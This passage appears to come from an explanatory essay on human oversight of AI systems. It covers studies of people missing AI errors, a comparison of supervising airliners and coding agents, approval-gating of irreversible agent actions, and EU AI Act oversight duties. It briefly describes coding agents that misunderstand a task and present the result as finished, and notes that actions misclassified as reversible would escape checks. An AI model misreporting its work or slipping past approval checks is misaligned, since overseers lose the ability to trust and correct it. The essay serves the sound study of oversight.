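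The evidence that accuracy itself matters is weak. When the AI was 95% accurate, each person saw only two errors of each type. In a follow-up with 587 people and an AI that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, accuracy had no significant effect on how many of its errors people caught, although the averages for two of the three error types were in the expected direction. *Bias in the Loop* also found that the accuracy of an AI's early suggestions made no meaningful difference to performance. People's attitudes mattered more, and those sceptical of AI caught more of its errors.

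People can also over-rely on an AI that is often wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had little confidence, and the model got 76 of them wrong. People who saw its suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the incorrect ones, so they could tell the two apart, but not nearly well enough. They may not have realised how poor the suggestions were, since these were the model's hardest questions.

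Experts have this problem too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark and told them, at random, that a person or an AI had given it. Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that the experts let unfairly harsh marks stand more often when they thought an AI was responsible.

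People may also rely on automation too little. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement justifies. If so, some users of very good systems waste effort on needless checks or overrule correct advice. A study that counts only the errors people fail to catch would miss both problems.

Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* also presents an argument by the researcher Cachon that workers reasonably put in less effort when an AI is so reliable that a check is unlikely to find anything. If checking an answer takes one minute and a firm pays only for errors found, the reward for each error has to be worth 10 minutes' work when one answer in 10 is wrong, but 1,000 minutes' work when one in 1,000 is. Inserting artificial errors, as airport software does with fake weapons,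 would give reviewers more to find without making the AI worse.

Using a second AI as the reviewer doesn't entirely avoid this problem. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked financial figures that another AI had drafted. It looked up more figures when told, truthfully, that errors were more common, and fewer when told they were rarer than they really were. An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, but someone still has to give it an accurate error rate, which gets harder to measure as errors become rare.

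### How these systems differ from fly-by-wire

A finding from one of these fields may not carry over to another, because the supervisors' jobs differ in ways that matter.

| | Fly-by-wire airliner | Uber's test car | AI in colonoscopy | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Calculated at less than one failure in a billion hours for each catastrophic type, with milder failures more common | Low enough to need a safety driver | Misses some growths | Varies greatly with the task |
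| Announces its own failure | Usually, but not always when it acts on false data | 0.2 seconds before impact | Not when it misses a growth | Sometimes asks for help, but can't report an error it hasn't detected |
| Safe stop | None in flight | Braking, but Uber had disabled emergency braking | The doctor carries on without it | Usually a pause, but a few actions can't be undone |
| Time to respond | Seconds to minutes | 5.6 seconds at most | Minutes | Unlimited before an approval, perhaps none when the agent runs alone |
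| Supervisor's preparation | Licence and regular simulator checks | Employer's responsibility | Medical training | No standard training or test |

The biggest difference between airliners and AI agents is reliability. An airline pilot may never meet a given failure in a whole career, whereas even Anthropic's staff stepped in an average of 3.3 times per session with Claude Code in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August. Those users often see the agent need help. But dealing with frequent small problems may not prepare them for a rare serious one, just as finding common targets didn't keep people alert to rare ones in Wolfe and colleagues' search experiments.

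AI agents also give less warning than aircraft do. When an Airbus's computers lose reliable airspeed data, the autopilot disconnects and an alarm sounds. An agent that has misunderstood its task usually carries on and presents the result as finished. This is more like Qantas Flight 72, where the computers acted on false data. Claude Code does stop to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which helps when it is unsure but doesn't catch the mistakes it is confident about.

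In other respects, people who supervise AI agents have an easier job than pilots, because they can usually stop the agent and think for as long as they like. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its agents' actions were irreversible, although it relied on its own AI to classify the actions and could see only part of what customers had built.

That figure also suggests how fewer approvals could produce better supervision. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and every dangerous action is irreversible. If the agent asks about everything, one request in 10,000 is dangerous. If it asks only about the 0.8% of actions that nobody can undo, the share rises to

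0.0001 ÷ 0.008 = 1 in 80.

People would see far fewer requests, and each would deserve much more suspicion. This benefit depends on the software sorting actions correctly, because nobody would check a dangerous action that it had misclassified as reversible.

Aviation is furthest ahead in training. Unlike pilots, most people who oversee coding agents have never faced a planned failure, so neither they nor their employers know how many failures they would catch. The study with 1,053 testers shows that overseers can be tested with planned failures without putting anything at risk.

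### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and education. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies Article 14 as the source of this duty. Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override or ignore its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

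These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval. General-purpose coding agents are not on the list of high-risk uses, so the duties would not cover most of the developers in these studies.

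The Act therefore requires several things that Uber's operator lacked, including a system designed with its supervisor's limits in mind, but the Act alone doesn't make the supervisor's job possible. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops whose instructions stated that organisations use an AI only if it is very good at its task, which makes its errors very hard for an overseer to find. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which people judged pretrial cases with and without a computer's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

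Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, and it doesn't require regular tests with simulated failures like those that pilots take. An organisation could run such tests itself to find out whether its overseers are effective.
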